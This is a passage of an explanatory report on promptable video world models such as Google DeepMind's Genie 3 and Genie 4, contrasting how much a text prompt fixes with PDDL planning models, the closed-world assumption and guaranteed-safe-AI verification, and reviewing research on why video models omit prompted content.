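# Promptable World Models: How Far a Text Prompt Determines the Simulated World

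## How a text prompt produces an interactive world

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change, given its state and an action. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that the mind holds a representation that mirrors the structure of the external world. In artificial intelligence, people have usually supplied the world models that planning programs use. These formal models are hand-written or machine-checkable descriptions of states, actions and transitions, and the planner searches through them for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

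Promptable world models replace that description with a neural network. A user supplies a prompt, which can be text, a picture or both, and the network generates an environment that the user can move around in. In practice, the environment is video that responds to key presses. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's Genie models.

The network learns the dynamics of such an environment, the rules by which one state of the world leads to the next, without anyone programming them. It learns them in pretraining, the large-scale training on video, images and text that happens before anyone prompts it. Typically, developers add noise to video, the network estimates the original, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. If water runs downhill in the training video, it will tend to run downhill in the generated world too.

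A planning agent that uses a hand-written model can consider only the objects and actions the model's author included, and some arguments for the safety of such agents depend on this limit. When a prompt replaces the hand-written model, the author writes only a few sentences and a trained network supplies everything else, so how much of the world the author determines is an open question.

### One session, step by step

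The sample prompts on the product page for the newest model, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, run from one line to several paragraphs. One of the shortest is "Environment: Royal Opera House show has just finished. Character: A member of the audience." It specifies a world and a character, the two core parts of a prompt according to *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's corresponding page for Genie 3.

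A session begins when a pretrained language model encodes the prompt as arrays of numbers that the video network can take as input. Liu and colleagues give the older language model T5 as an example. The arrays contain no entry listing the opera house's doors, and no rule for what happens when somebody opens one.

The next step is to produce the first frame, which some systems generate directly from the text and others get from a separate image generator. Genie 2, the model of December 2024, used a separate generator and never received the text. According to Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, a user described a world, the image generator Imagen 3 generated images of it, the user picked a favourite, and Genie 2 started from that image. Project Genie, the web application through which Google's subscribers use the later models, keeps a version of this step. According to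 Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, users can preview an image of their world, modify it, and choose a first-person or third-person view before they enter.

Image prompts work the same way, with the user's own picture as the starting point. Parker-Holder and colleagues started Genie 2 from photographs and concept art, and in the worlds generated from photographs, grass moved in the wind. A picture specifies far more of the visible scene than a sentence does, but it doesn't directly show what lies behind the camera or around the corner, so the network has to generate that as soon as the user turns.

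Most systems then let the user walk and turn the camera with keys, and some accept a continuous camera path. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for the stability of such worlds, reduces the controls of many different models to nine inputs (eight keys and "idle").

After each action the network predicts the next frame. Liu and colleagues write the step as

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next frame, aₜ is the user's latest action, and cₜ is the condition, which covers text, a reference image or an editing instruction. Hₜ is the history of all earlier frames, actions and conditions. The sign ~ means the system samples the frame from a probability distribution, so two runs with the same prompt and key presses can differ. A textbook planning model has a transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the current state. The video model uses the record of past frames in place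 of that state.

A conventional game engine keeps a table of where each object is and renders pictures from it. Genie 3 has no such table. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) contrast the model with methods that need an explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene, and state that it creates its worlds frame by frame from the description and the user's actions. At 24 frames per second, one minute of play requires 1,440 successive predictions, each based on the ones before it, so small errors accumulate.

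An ordinary video generator cannot respond to a user as the video plays, because it takes a single instruction and produces the whole clip together, with later frames influencing earlier ones. An interactive model must finish each frame before it receives the user's next input. *minWM* (2026), an open-source framework, documents how to convert an ordinary generator into an interactive one. The developers first fine-tune a pretrained text-to-video model to follow camera movements. They then distil it, which means training a faster model to reproduce the fine-tuned model's results in a few computing steps and in strict time order.

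The user can also type a new prompt while the session runs. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call the results promptable world events, such as a change of weather or the arrival of a new character. In the formula, only cₜ changes, so the model generates what comes next from the new prompt and all the earlier frames. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) gives the clearest open demonstration, using different prompts to produce several continuations of one opening image, a ride on a winged creature towards a jungle temple. Prompts such as "winter" and "pixel art" changed the whole scene, while "fireworks" and "fish" added something to one part of it.

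### Conditioning and classifier-free guidance

Conditioning means feeding the prompt to the generator to shift the probabilities of what appears. *WorldCam* (2026), a system for generating explorable game worlds, shows the mechanism in detail because it builds on the openly available video model Wan 2.1.

Wan is a diffusion model. It begins with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a clean picture remains, and it does this on a compressed numerical version of the video rather than on the pixels. At each step the network estimates the direction in which the noisy numbers should move. Two kinds of layer contribute to the estimate. Self-attention layers relate each patch of the video to other patches, across the picture and across time. Cross-attention layers relate each patch to the words of the prompt. During training the correct answer is

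(z₀ − zₜ) / (1 − t)

where z₀ is the clean video, zₜ is the noisy version at time t, and the fraction is therefore the distance still to go divided by the time still left. Training penalises the squared difference between this quantity and the network's estimate.

The text is therefore one input to an estimate. It affects the result because captions in the training data carry information about their clips, so a caption that mentions snow makes white ground a better guess. No step checks whether the finished frame contains a requested opera house or audience member, so whether one appears depends on how strongly the training data associates it with the words in the prompt.

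Developers often find the plain effect too weak and amplify it with classifier-free guidance. At every denoising step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the system combines them:

guided = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The weight w sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Values above 1 move the result further in the same direction. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 without text and 0.5 with text for one of the many thousands of numbers in a compressed frame, then w = 6 gives a guided value of 0.2 + 6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.0, well outside the range between the two predictions.

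Now take a second number, for which the network predicts 0.4 with or without the text. The guided value is 0.4 + 6 × 0 = 0.4, and it would stay at 0.4 for any w. Guidance strengthens only the changes the prompt already makes to the prediction. Those changes can include details the prompt doesn't mention. If the words "opera house" make red velvet seats more likely, guidance amplifies that effect too.

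Classifier-free guidance also works on inputs other than text. Parker-Holder and colleagues report using it in Genie 2 to make the world respond better to the player's actions. It requires two predictions per step instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation, and speed matters a great deal when the model must produce 24 frames per second. The demonstrations of Genie 2 came from the slow, undistilled version; a distilled version ran in real time at lower quality.

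Google has published little about its later models. A short technical description of Genie 2 explains that an autoencoder compresses the video and a large transformer predicts the compressed frames one after another, using only earlier frames. The Genie 3 announcement describes frame-by-frame generation and the need to refer back to earlier moments, but it gives neither an architecture nor a guidance weight. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google's Genie 3 Is What Science Fiction Looks Like* (2025) remarked nine days after the launch that no paper had appeared. The Genie 4 product page credits Gemini Omni, another Google model, with anchoring simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour, but does not explain how. Explanations of how a prompt acts inside Genie 3 or Genie 4 therefore rely on analogy with Genie 2 and open systems such as *WorldCam*. The analogy is probably good for the general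 loop, but it is much weaker for details that determine how much influence a prompt has, such as how strongly the text weighs against the frame history.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025 as its first world model to allow real-time interaction. It generates worlds from text at 720p. In the announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed its limits. An agent inside the world can directly perform only a narrow range of actions, and larger changes come from prompts typed by someone outside it. Interactions among several independent agents are hard to model accurately. The model does not reproduce real places with geographic accuracy, and legible writing often appears only when the prompt supplies the words.

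Google first opened Project Genie, without the promptable events, on 29 January 2026, only to American subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a paid plan. Rivas and colleagues warned those subscribers that generated worlds might not always closely follow the prompt, the image or real-world physics.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (*Genie 4*, 2026) announced the successor on 27 October 2026, initially for a small group of testers. Genie 4 generates sound with the picture, including speech from characters who answer the user, and its makers claim better physics and more natural human movement. Users can edit the world by typing while it runs. Rivas and Kumar (*Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) opened it to Ultra subscribers on 18 November. A day later, Google (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026) offered it to software developers, again at 720p.

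Genie 4's product page lists most of the same limits as Genie 3. Google DeepMind adds that visual details and object persistence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs and after several complex edits, and that real-time audio needs to be more accurate. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) also reports a delay in camera control, which Google acknowledges.

Press reports disagree on how long these worlds last. The Indian Express reported that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double its predecessor's limit", which would give Genie 3 one minute, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter had written "a few minutes". gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) also reports a doubling from one minute to two, but as the maximum length of an experience. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) attributes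 the claim of doubled consistency to TechCrunch and gives the new duration as "up to a few minutes". Consistency is a property of the generated world, while a session limit is a product decision, so the two need to be listed separately. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* gives another figure, from a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference.

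| What the figure measures | Model | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest session in Project Genie, January 2026 | Genie 3 | 60 seconds | Rivas and colleagues |
| Longest session in Project Genie, November 2026 | Genie 3 | 3 minutes | Mynavi News |
| Continuous interaction | Genie 3 | a few minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Continuous interaction, mid-November 2026 | Genie 4 | a few minutes | Google DeepMind |
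| Continuous interaction, after the opening to subscribers | Genie 4 | about 1 minute | Mynavi News |
| Scene remains largely consistent | Genie 3 | several minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Scene begins to lose consistency | Genie 3 | after about 1 minute | WN Hub |
| Scene remains consistent | Genie 4 | up to 2 minutes | The Indian Express |
| How far back visual memory reaches | Genie 3 | up to 1 minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |

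The one-minute figure for Genie 3 could come from the 60-second cap, the reach of its visual memory, or the conference talk. The talk can be reconciled with the announcement, because a world can start to lose details after a minute and still be "largely" consistent after three. But this evidence is not enough to conclude that the new model is "twice as consistent as Genie 3". Mynavi News points out that subscribers who want a longer session are currently better off with the older model, because Google raised that model's cap the same month it released the new one.

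### Gemini as director

The larger change in Genie 4 is that Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, now writes the text that reaches the world model. DeepMind, quoted by NDTV, says that Gemini adapts the user's prompt to the surrounding scene and "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. If a user in the opera house foyer types "make it rain", Gemini might reasonably pass this on as rain against the windows or as a leak in the ceiling, though the user specified neither.

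Gemini also plans when a goal takes several steps. According to Mynavi News, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast model in the family, continuously monitors the scene and splits the goal into steps. It checks the generated frames for whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan when the world changes or the user intervenes. The Indian Express compares this role to a film director's, with Genie 4 producing the pictures.

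In a Google DeepMind robotics experiment, a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation was rendering. One demonstration simulated Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing checkers.

In terms of the loop, Gemini writes part of cₜ, the condition at each moment, so the user's prompt alone no longer determines even the text input. Gemini also compares the picture with the request and tries again if it judges that the step failed, which conditioning alone does not do. This check is a learned model's judgement of a picture, and none of these accounts includes a figure for how often Gemini accepts a failed step, so the size of the improvement is unknown. DeepMind presents the pairing as an early step towards "hybrid world models", in which language models and code supply structured reasoning and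 a video model supplies the sensory detail.

### Other systems and present uses

Google's competitors include the video company Runway, which released GWM Worlds 2 some months before Genie 4, and Alibaba, which offers a closed model called Happy Oyster. Like Genie 4, GWM Worlds 2 responds to user inputs and generates audio. *WorldRoamBench* distinguishes research models by their controls: Matrix-Game 3.0 responds to keyboard commands, LingBot-World to camera paths, and Yume 1.5 to text instructions that guide both motion and events. To compare them, the benchmark gives every model an opening image and a list of key presses. This is a sensible way to test stability, but it leaves the text prompt out of the comparison.

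Entertainment is the most immediate use. Google promotes Genie 4 for early game prototypes and for pre-visualisation, the rough staging of film scenes before a shoot. The Indian Express also mentions interactive learning, such as a student entering a historical painting and talking to the people in it. For these uses, content that the prompt did not mention is often welcome because the user wants the model to fill out the scene.

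A prompt has to specify more when the simulation is for machines. Developers of self-driving cars want to stage rare and dangerous situations without using a real road, and Liu and colleagues list driving among the main fields of application. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 as the basis of a specialised driving simulator, though it cites Wikipedia for this. The robot experiments with Gemini similarly aim to rehearse a task in simulation before a physical machine attempts it. Details the prompt didn't request can do harm in such simulations. A prompt will seldom mention the floor, for example, and if the simulated floor has the wrong grip, the robot may learn the wrong movement.

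DeepMind stresses agent training more than any other use. Its researchers have placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual settings, inside worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3. Genie 3 received SIMA's navigation actions but not its goal. The Free Press Journal considers two minutes short for a long training run, and this limit confines the method to brief tasks for now.

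## What a formal model fixes and a prompt leaves open

A hand-written planning model contains only what its author put in, and fixed conventions settle everything the author left out. Those conventions don't apply to prompts, and a generated world contains many details that nobody wrote down, such as how slippery the floor is.

### Planning models in PDDL

A classical planning model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ and an initial state s₀. *GenePlan* (2026), a system that uses language models to solve planning tasks, writes the transition function as γ: S × A → S. In other words, a state and a legal action together determine exactly one next state. The planner looks for a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from s₀ to one of the goal states S_G, so a plan is valid if

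γ(…γ(γ(s₀, a₁), a₂)…, aₙ) ∈ S_G

People usually write these models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott developed it with the committee of a 1998 planning competition, and ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page for a later competition, describes it as the standard language for the purpose. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the original manual, intended it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its possible actions and their effects. A domain definition holds these general rules, and a problem definition adds the objects, initial state and goal of one task. Here is a complete model of a room with one door, one box and one robot:

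```
(define (domain room)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types box door place)
  (:constants doorway - place)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?p - place)
               (box-at ?b - box ?p - place)
               (open ?d - door))
  (:action push
    :parameters (?b - box ?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (box-at ?b ?from))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (box-at ?b ?to)
                 (not (robot-at ?from)) (not (box-at ?b ?from))))
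  (:action open-door
    :parameters (?d - door)
    :precondition (robot-at doorway)
    :effect (open ?d)))

(define (problem move-box)
  (:domain room)
  (:objects box1 - box  door1 - door  middle - place)
  (:init (robot-at middle) (box-at box1 middle))
  (:goal (box-at box1 doorway)))
```

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about objects, and names with question marks are variables. The robot needs no separate entry because there is only one and "robot-at" records its location.

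Filling in the variables with the listed objects gives this world five possible facts: the robot is in the middle, the robot is in the doorway, the box is in the middle, the box is in the doorway, and the door is open. Five such facts give 2⁵ = 32 states by the formula in *D-VAL* (2021), which presents a tool for comparing planning models. Of these, 24 make no sense because they put the robot or the box in two places or nowhere. From the initial state, the two actions can reach only four states: robot and box together in the middle or in the doorway, with the door shut or open. The robot can never walk away from the box because the file has no action for walking alone.

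The word "door" adds nothing to the model. According to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, predicates have no intrinsic meaning, and only the actions and the initial state determine how they behave. No precondition in the file mentions "open", so opening the door changes nothing else. The robot can't go through it, and the model contains no place on the other side. A planner that uses this file therefore cannot produce a plan for leaving the room. The confinement argument for safe planning agents starts from this kind of limit.

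### The closed-world assumption

The initial state above has no entry for the door, yet a planner will treat the door as shut because it makes the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes this assumption for programs that answer questions from a database. In its example, an airline's database lists the flights that exist, so someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question unanswered.

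A second example in the paper shows why ordinary logic is not enough. There are four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C), and a table of four facts about who teaches whom. The table shows a and b teaching B. If somebody asks who does *not* teach B, the natural answer is c and d, but ordinary logic returns nobody, because no negative fact follows from the table. To get the natural answer, the database would also need the eight teacher-student pairs that don't hold. Reiter's assumption supplies them automatically, by adding the negation of every simple fact that the database DB cannot prove:

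DB ∪ {¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t)}

Here P is a predicate, t is the object or objects it applies to, and ⊬ means "does not prove".

Eight extra facts would be manageable, but most domains have far more negative facts than positive ones. Reiter wrote in *On Reasoning by Default*, "Most of what we know about any world is negative." For example, nobody could list every object that isn't in a room.

Reiter stressed that the assumption requires complete knowledge. If the database's author leaves out an entry because they don't know whether a teaches C, the assumption makes it false that a teaches C. The assumption can also produce contradictions. If a database contains only "the box is by the door or by the window", neither location follows from that statement, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts it. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where each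 statement has at most one positive part. A PDDL initial state avoids the problem because it is a list of facts without any "or", but an ordinary description of a room can contain one.

In the original PDDL specification, Ghallab and colleagues treated any predicate not explicitly true in the initial conditions as false, unless the author declares the domain open-world. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) gives the same rule for current PDDL.

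This rule covers only facts about objects that already have names. It settles that box1 isn't in the doorway, but it doesn't rule out a box2. To rule that out, a planner relies on domain closure, which Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* describes as the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. In planning, the finite list of objects expresses this assumption. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (2022) defines a planning task so that every fact one can build from the listed objects is either true or false at the start. With both assumptions, a planner can treat an unmentioned cat as absent.

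Ghallab and colleagues use a similar convention for actions, under which a predicate keeps its truth value in the next state unless the action's effects mention it. Pushing the box therefore leaves a shut door shut, even though the model's author never wrote that down.

An author can still leave something open in a formal model. *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (Reiter, 1983) shows how a database can record that somebody supplies a certain part without recording who. The method gives the unknown supplier a new name and omits the axioms that would distinguish it from the known suppliers. A program can then no longer conclude that supplier A doesn't supply the part. Anyone who checks the database can find this uncertainty.

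### Guaranteed safe AI

A planner's model can also support a proof that a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group several research programmes of this kind under the name guaranteed safe AI. All of them combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
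- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. The verifier needs a world model because safety usually concerns outcomes. Without one, it can check which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether an output leads to someone getting hurt.

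In the PDDL room, a safety specification might require that the box never stands in the doorway while the door is open. Model checking, a standard verification method, tests this by searching every state the model can reach. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses it to plan missions for an underwater vehicle. The checker searches for a state that meets a given condition and prints the actions that lead there, or "no" if it can't reach one. For the room it would print two actions, pushing the box to the doorway and opening the door. If the author then deletes the action for opening doors, only two states remain reachable and neither breaks the rule, so no plan of any length can break it.

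However, the proof holds only relative to the model. If the real door opens when the box bumps into it, the proof remains correct, but the rule is still broken in the real room. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their definition by saying that the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and conservatively overapproximate them where feasible.

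To overapproximate is to allow more outcomes than will actually occur. An engineer who doesn't know how far the box slides could let each push end at any of several places, and the verifier would then have to show that all of them are acceptable. People are too complex to predict, so the world model can also contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against every one. The drawback is that the verifier will reject some plans that would have been safe in reality.

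The model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. For a rule about blocked doorways, it can leave out the colour of the box. It can also be imperfect, as long as someone can bound its errors. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proven over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound falls as the run gets longer. An error rate of one in a thousand per frame would reduce it to about 24% over the 1,440 frames in a minute of Genie 3.

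Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 is having no world model, and Level 1 is "a trained black-box world simulator". Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires formal verification against the laws of physics. A promptable world model fits Level 1. The concern with learned models in general is that many make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

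### Sets of models and distributions over rollouts

A formal specification D picks out a set of permitted models M(D), namely all the models consistent with what it states. Closed-world conventions can shrink this set to a single model, while an overapproximation deliberately makes it larger. To prove a requirement r from D is to show that every member satisfies it:

for all m in M(D), r holds in m

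A prompt c picks out no such set. It gives a probability distribution over rollouts, P(rollout | c, actions). If the prompt stays the same throughout, the frame-by-frame formula for a video world model makes this distribution a product:

P(o₁, …, o_T | c, actions) = p(o₁ | c) × p(o₂ | H₁, a₁, c) × … × p(o_T | H_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, c)

Each factor is the network's probability for one frame, given the history H, the latest action a and the prompt. The prompt changes these probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that an unwanted rollout has probability zero.

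Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic world models and probabilistic bounds, but calculating such a bound for a video model would require adding up the probabilities of all the rollouts that violate r, and there are far too many possible videos for that. People can instead sample some rollouts and count the failures. A PDDL file is much easier to examine. Language models can now write such files from ordinary text, and *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts them as programs partly because people can edit them independently of the model that produced them.

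A measure of how strongly a prompt constrains a world helps in comparing prompts. The working definition used here doesn't come from any of the works cited. Let c be the text the user typed, even if another model rewrites it before it reaches the world model. Let r be a requirement that someone can check in a finished rollout, such as "the room contains a box". The prompt's constraint on r is P(r | c), the probability that a rollout satisfies r with the prompt, compared with P(r), the probability without it. Everything else, including the actions and any starting image, should stay the same in both cases.

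The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the comparison works. They describe two hypothetical sets of 100 rooms, one generated without text and the other from the prompt "A room with one door, one box and one robot."

| Requirement | Satisfied without the prompt | Satisfied with the prompt | What the prompt contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a box | 10 | 95 | A strong constraint |
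| There is a floor | 99 | 99 | Nothing |
| There is no window | 40 | 40 | Nothing |
| There is no second box | 97 | 70 | It made the requirement less likely |

The floor shows why both numbers are necessary. Almost every room has a floor, but not because of the prompt, and a different network might behave differently given the same words. The last row covers prompts that make the author's intended result less likely, because mentioning a box could make boxes in general more likely. Classifier-free guidance makes a similar comparison inside the network.

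For safety, the success rate with the prompt matters more than the improvement. An increase from 10 to 95 is large, but five rooms in a hundred still lack the box. Even a perfect score would be weaker than a proof. If all 100 sampled rooms met a requirement, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and that figure would apply only to the tested prompt and actions.

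### One room, three descriptions

Suppose three people describe the same room. One writes the PDDL file above, and another types the one-sentence prompt. The third photographs the robot, the box and the closed door, and a world model uses the photograph as the first frame.

| | PDDL file | Text prompt | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other objects | None exist | Open | Settled for what is visible in the first frame, open for anything hidden |
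| Outside the view | Nothing exists beyond the two listed places | Open | Open, apart from clues such as shadows |
| When the robot pushes the box | Robot and box move to the chosen place and the door stays as it was | Open | Open, though the visible materials make some results more likely |

A detail is "open" if the description doesn't determine it but the generated video has to. A database can omit whether a wall has a window, but a picture of the wall has to show it with or without one. The closest thing in the older literature is the default assignment. Reiter took an example from the knowledge-representation language KRL, in which an airline travel system assumed that a person's home town was Palo Alto unless there was information to the contrary. A programmer could find the line of code that set this default and change it. A trained network also has defaults, but no line of code specifies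 whether rooms have windows.

Most readers would take "one box" in the text prompt to mean exactly one box. They are following a convention between people, and the network doesn't apply that convention when it generates a frame.

The photograph settles some facts and leaves others open. *Towards a logical reconstruction of a theory for locally closed databases* studies databases that are complete only in certain areas, called windows of expertise. A fact missing from such a database is false if it falls inside a window and unknown otherwise. A human viewer can read a photograph in roughly the same way. If no chair is visible in the middle of the floor, there is no chair there, but one could be behind the camera or hidden by the box. For a world model, the photograph settles even the visible part only in the first frame, because the network samples all the later ones.

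In PDDL, the push has the same result every time, and the model includes no weight, friction or balance that could change it. The box can't tip over because no predicate describes a tipped box. In a world generated from text, the box might slide in one run and tip over or stay where it is in the next. Sliding is a better guess from a photograph of a cardboard box on smooth tiles than from one of a steel crate on carpet, but neither photograph contains a rule that determines the result.

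A complete set of rules can still be wrong about the real room. If someone is standing behind the door and the PDDL author didn't think of it, the planner will treat the doorway as clear, and a proof based on the file will contain the same mistake. In some runs, a generated world might include a person nobody asked for, because videos of opening doors sometimes show people behind them. This could help an engineer notice what the file left out, but runs in which nobody appears are no evidence that the real doorway is clear.

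## How reliably stated content appears

Video models often leave out content stated in the prompt. Researchers measure this as prompt adherence, the degree to which the generated content matches the prompt. The most detailed evidence on why models omit this content comes from non-interactive video generators. Benchmarks for interactive systems cover longer sessions and more kinds of instruction, but they are better for ranking models than for explaining failures.

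### Failed clips show an easier scene

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, asked the open video model Mochi to show a wave rushing in and flattening a tall sandcastle on a beach. Mochi produced a convincing beach and castle, but the wave never came, and the castle was still standing in the last frame. The clip looked much like one they generated from the shorter prompt "A tall sandcastle standing on a beach."

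They argue that failures generally follow this pattern: the model makes a good video of an easier prompt. To get the easier prompt, they take the original request and delete or relax its difficult part. (They call the result the "default prompt", which is a different use of "default" from a model's habitual choice for something the prompt leaves open.) The study covers three types of failure:

- **Rare compositions** combine things that seldom occur together. A request for a snowy beach with waves comes back as a tropical beach.
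- **Negations** exclude something. A highway at sunset "with no vehicles" comes back with vehicles.
- **Late events** have to happen partway through the clip, like the wave that flattens the castle.

To check the idea, they generated 24 clips directly from easier prompts, eight for each type, and had a vision-language model judge whether each clip showed the easier scene. It found the easier scene in all eight late-event clips, six of the eight rare-composition clips and four of the eight negation clips. They consider the negation result uninformative because a highway can be empty by accident. With only eight clips per type, the idea is plausible for rare compositions and late events but not firmly established.

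The main experiment used 400 prompts of each type, 50 in each of eight categories. The rare compositions included a penguin in a sandy desert and a rainbow at night, and some of the negations excluded several objects at once. Kang and Zwicker generated one clip per prompt with each of three models, and an automated judge labelled each clip a success or a failure.

| Type of request | Mochi failed | HunyuanVideo failed | CogVideoX failed |
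|---|---|---|---|
| Rare composition | 47.2% | 37.5% | 51.8% |
| Negation | 36.5% | 44.2% | 38.8% |
| Late event | 49.5% | 55.5% | 68.8% |

These rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because every prompt was written to provoke a failure. Failure rates also varied widely between categories. CogVideoX failed every prompt in which one event had to cause another, but no model failed any prompt that implied an exclusion through the word "only", without a negation word.

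Prompt failures are hard to predict from wording alone. Among prompts for rare compositions, a predictor that used the prompt's complexity, a rating of how unusual the scene is and the text encoder's representation of the prompt did no better than guessing on two of the three models. There was also only weak agreement between models on which rare compositions were difficult. Even on one model, a single clip is a noisy measurement. When the researchers generated clips for 160 late-event prompts with three random seeds, only 60 to 64% of the prompts got the same label all three times.

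### Raising the guidance scale

When a model leaves something out, users commonly raise the guidance scale, the weight w in classifier-free guidance. Kang and Zwicker raised it on Mochi from 4.5 to 9.0 and regenerated all 1,200 clips. They also measured how often a failed prompt succeeds on a retry with a new seed at the normal scale.

| Type of request | Failed at normal scale | Failed at raised scale | Share of failures the raised scale repaired | Share of failures a new seed repaired |
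|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare composition | 47.2% | 29.7% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Negation | 36.5% | 40.7% | 17.1% | 25.0% |
| Late event | 49.5% | 52.7% | 32.8% | 27.9% |

Raising the scale clearly improved rare compositions. For late events, it fixed about 65 clips but ruined about 78 that had been fine, so the overall rate barely changed.

In the negation row, the 17.1% comes from all 400 prompts and the 25.0% from a subset of 160, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The increase in failures from 36.5% to 40.7% may also be due to chance. In three repeats where both clips of a pair started from the same random noise, the failure rate fell by 2.5 points, rose by 0.6 and fell by 2.6. A larger scale therefore seems to repair few negation failures on Mochi, and probably no more than another attempt would.

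Methods designed for one type of failure did better on that type. A method that steers generation away from the forbidden content repaired 50.0% of negation failures, and another that treats early and late frames differently repaired 50.5% of late-event failures. Kang co-authored the papers that introduced these methods and the three sets of test prompts, so independent replication would be valuable.

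### The demand score

Since guidance amplifies only what the prompt already changes in the prediction, Kang and Zwicker measured how large that change is for the difficult part of a prompt, and called the result demand. At each denoising step, the network makes three predictions from the same noisy video: one with the full prompt, one with the easier prompt and one with no text. Demand is the average, over a set of steps, of

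‖full − easier‖ / ‖full − no text‖

The bars stand for the size of a difference, added up over all the numbers in the prediction. The numerator is the change made by the difficult part of the prompt alone. The denominator is the change made by the whole prompt, which is the difference that guidance multiplies by w. If the full sandcastle prompt changes the prediction by 10 units and adding the wave changes it by 1, demand is 0.1.

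A value near 0 means the prediction is almost the same with or without the wave in the prompt, so the words describing it have little influence on the video. A value near 1 means adding the wave changes the prediction about as much as the entire prompt does. The first quarter of the denoising steps is enough to rank prompts reliably, so computing the score takes about a quarter of the compute of a full generation.

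For rare compositions and late events, failed prompts had lower average demand than successful ones. This may be because words that barely change the prediction leave the video close to what it would have been without them. A larger scale can strengthen a weak effect enough for the requested content to appear, such as snow on a beach. Among rare compositions, a larger scale repaired 64.9% of failures with demand above a fitted threshold of 0.59, compared with 38.5% of those below it. The threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.14.

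A larger scale doesn't help the sandcastle in the same way. The scale applies equally to every frame, so it can give the word "wave" more influence over the whole clip but can't make the wave arrive at the end.

Negations showed the opposite pattern, with higher demand among the failures. Kang and Zwicker suggest that "no vehicles" changes the prediction a lot, but towards vehicles. Demand can't show this directly because it measures the size of a change, not its direction. In its simplest form, their explanation implies that a larger scale should add more vehicles and cause more failures. This didn't happen at any of the three raised scales they tried, so they make only the weaker claim that no scale corrects the problem on Mochi.

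The correlations between demand and failure are small. For negations, the correlation is 0.29 on HunyuanVideo, 0.15 on CogVideoX and only 0.09 on Mochi, a value that could easily arise by chance in 400 prompts. Adding demand to the text-based predictors improved failure prediction only modestly, and hardly at all on CogVideoX. The demand score is more useful for choosing what to try after a failure than for predicting failures.

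### A second model behaved differently

The CogVideoX results are the largest problem for any general rule. When Kang and Zwicker raised the model's scale from 7.0 to 12.0, failures on rare compositions rose from 51.8% to 71.8%, and failures on negations fell from 38.8% to 25.5%. Both changes are in the opposite direction from the main results on Mochi.

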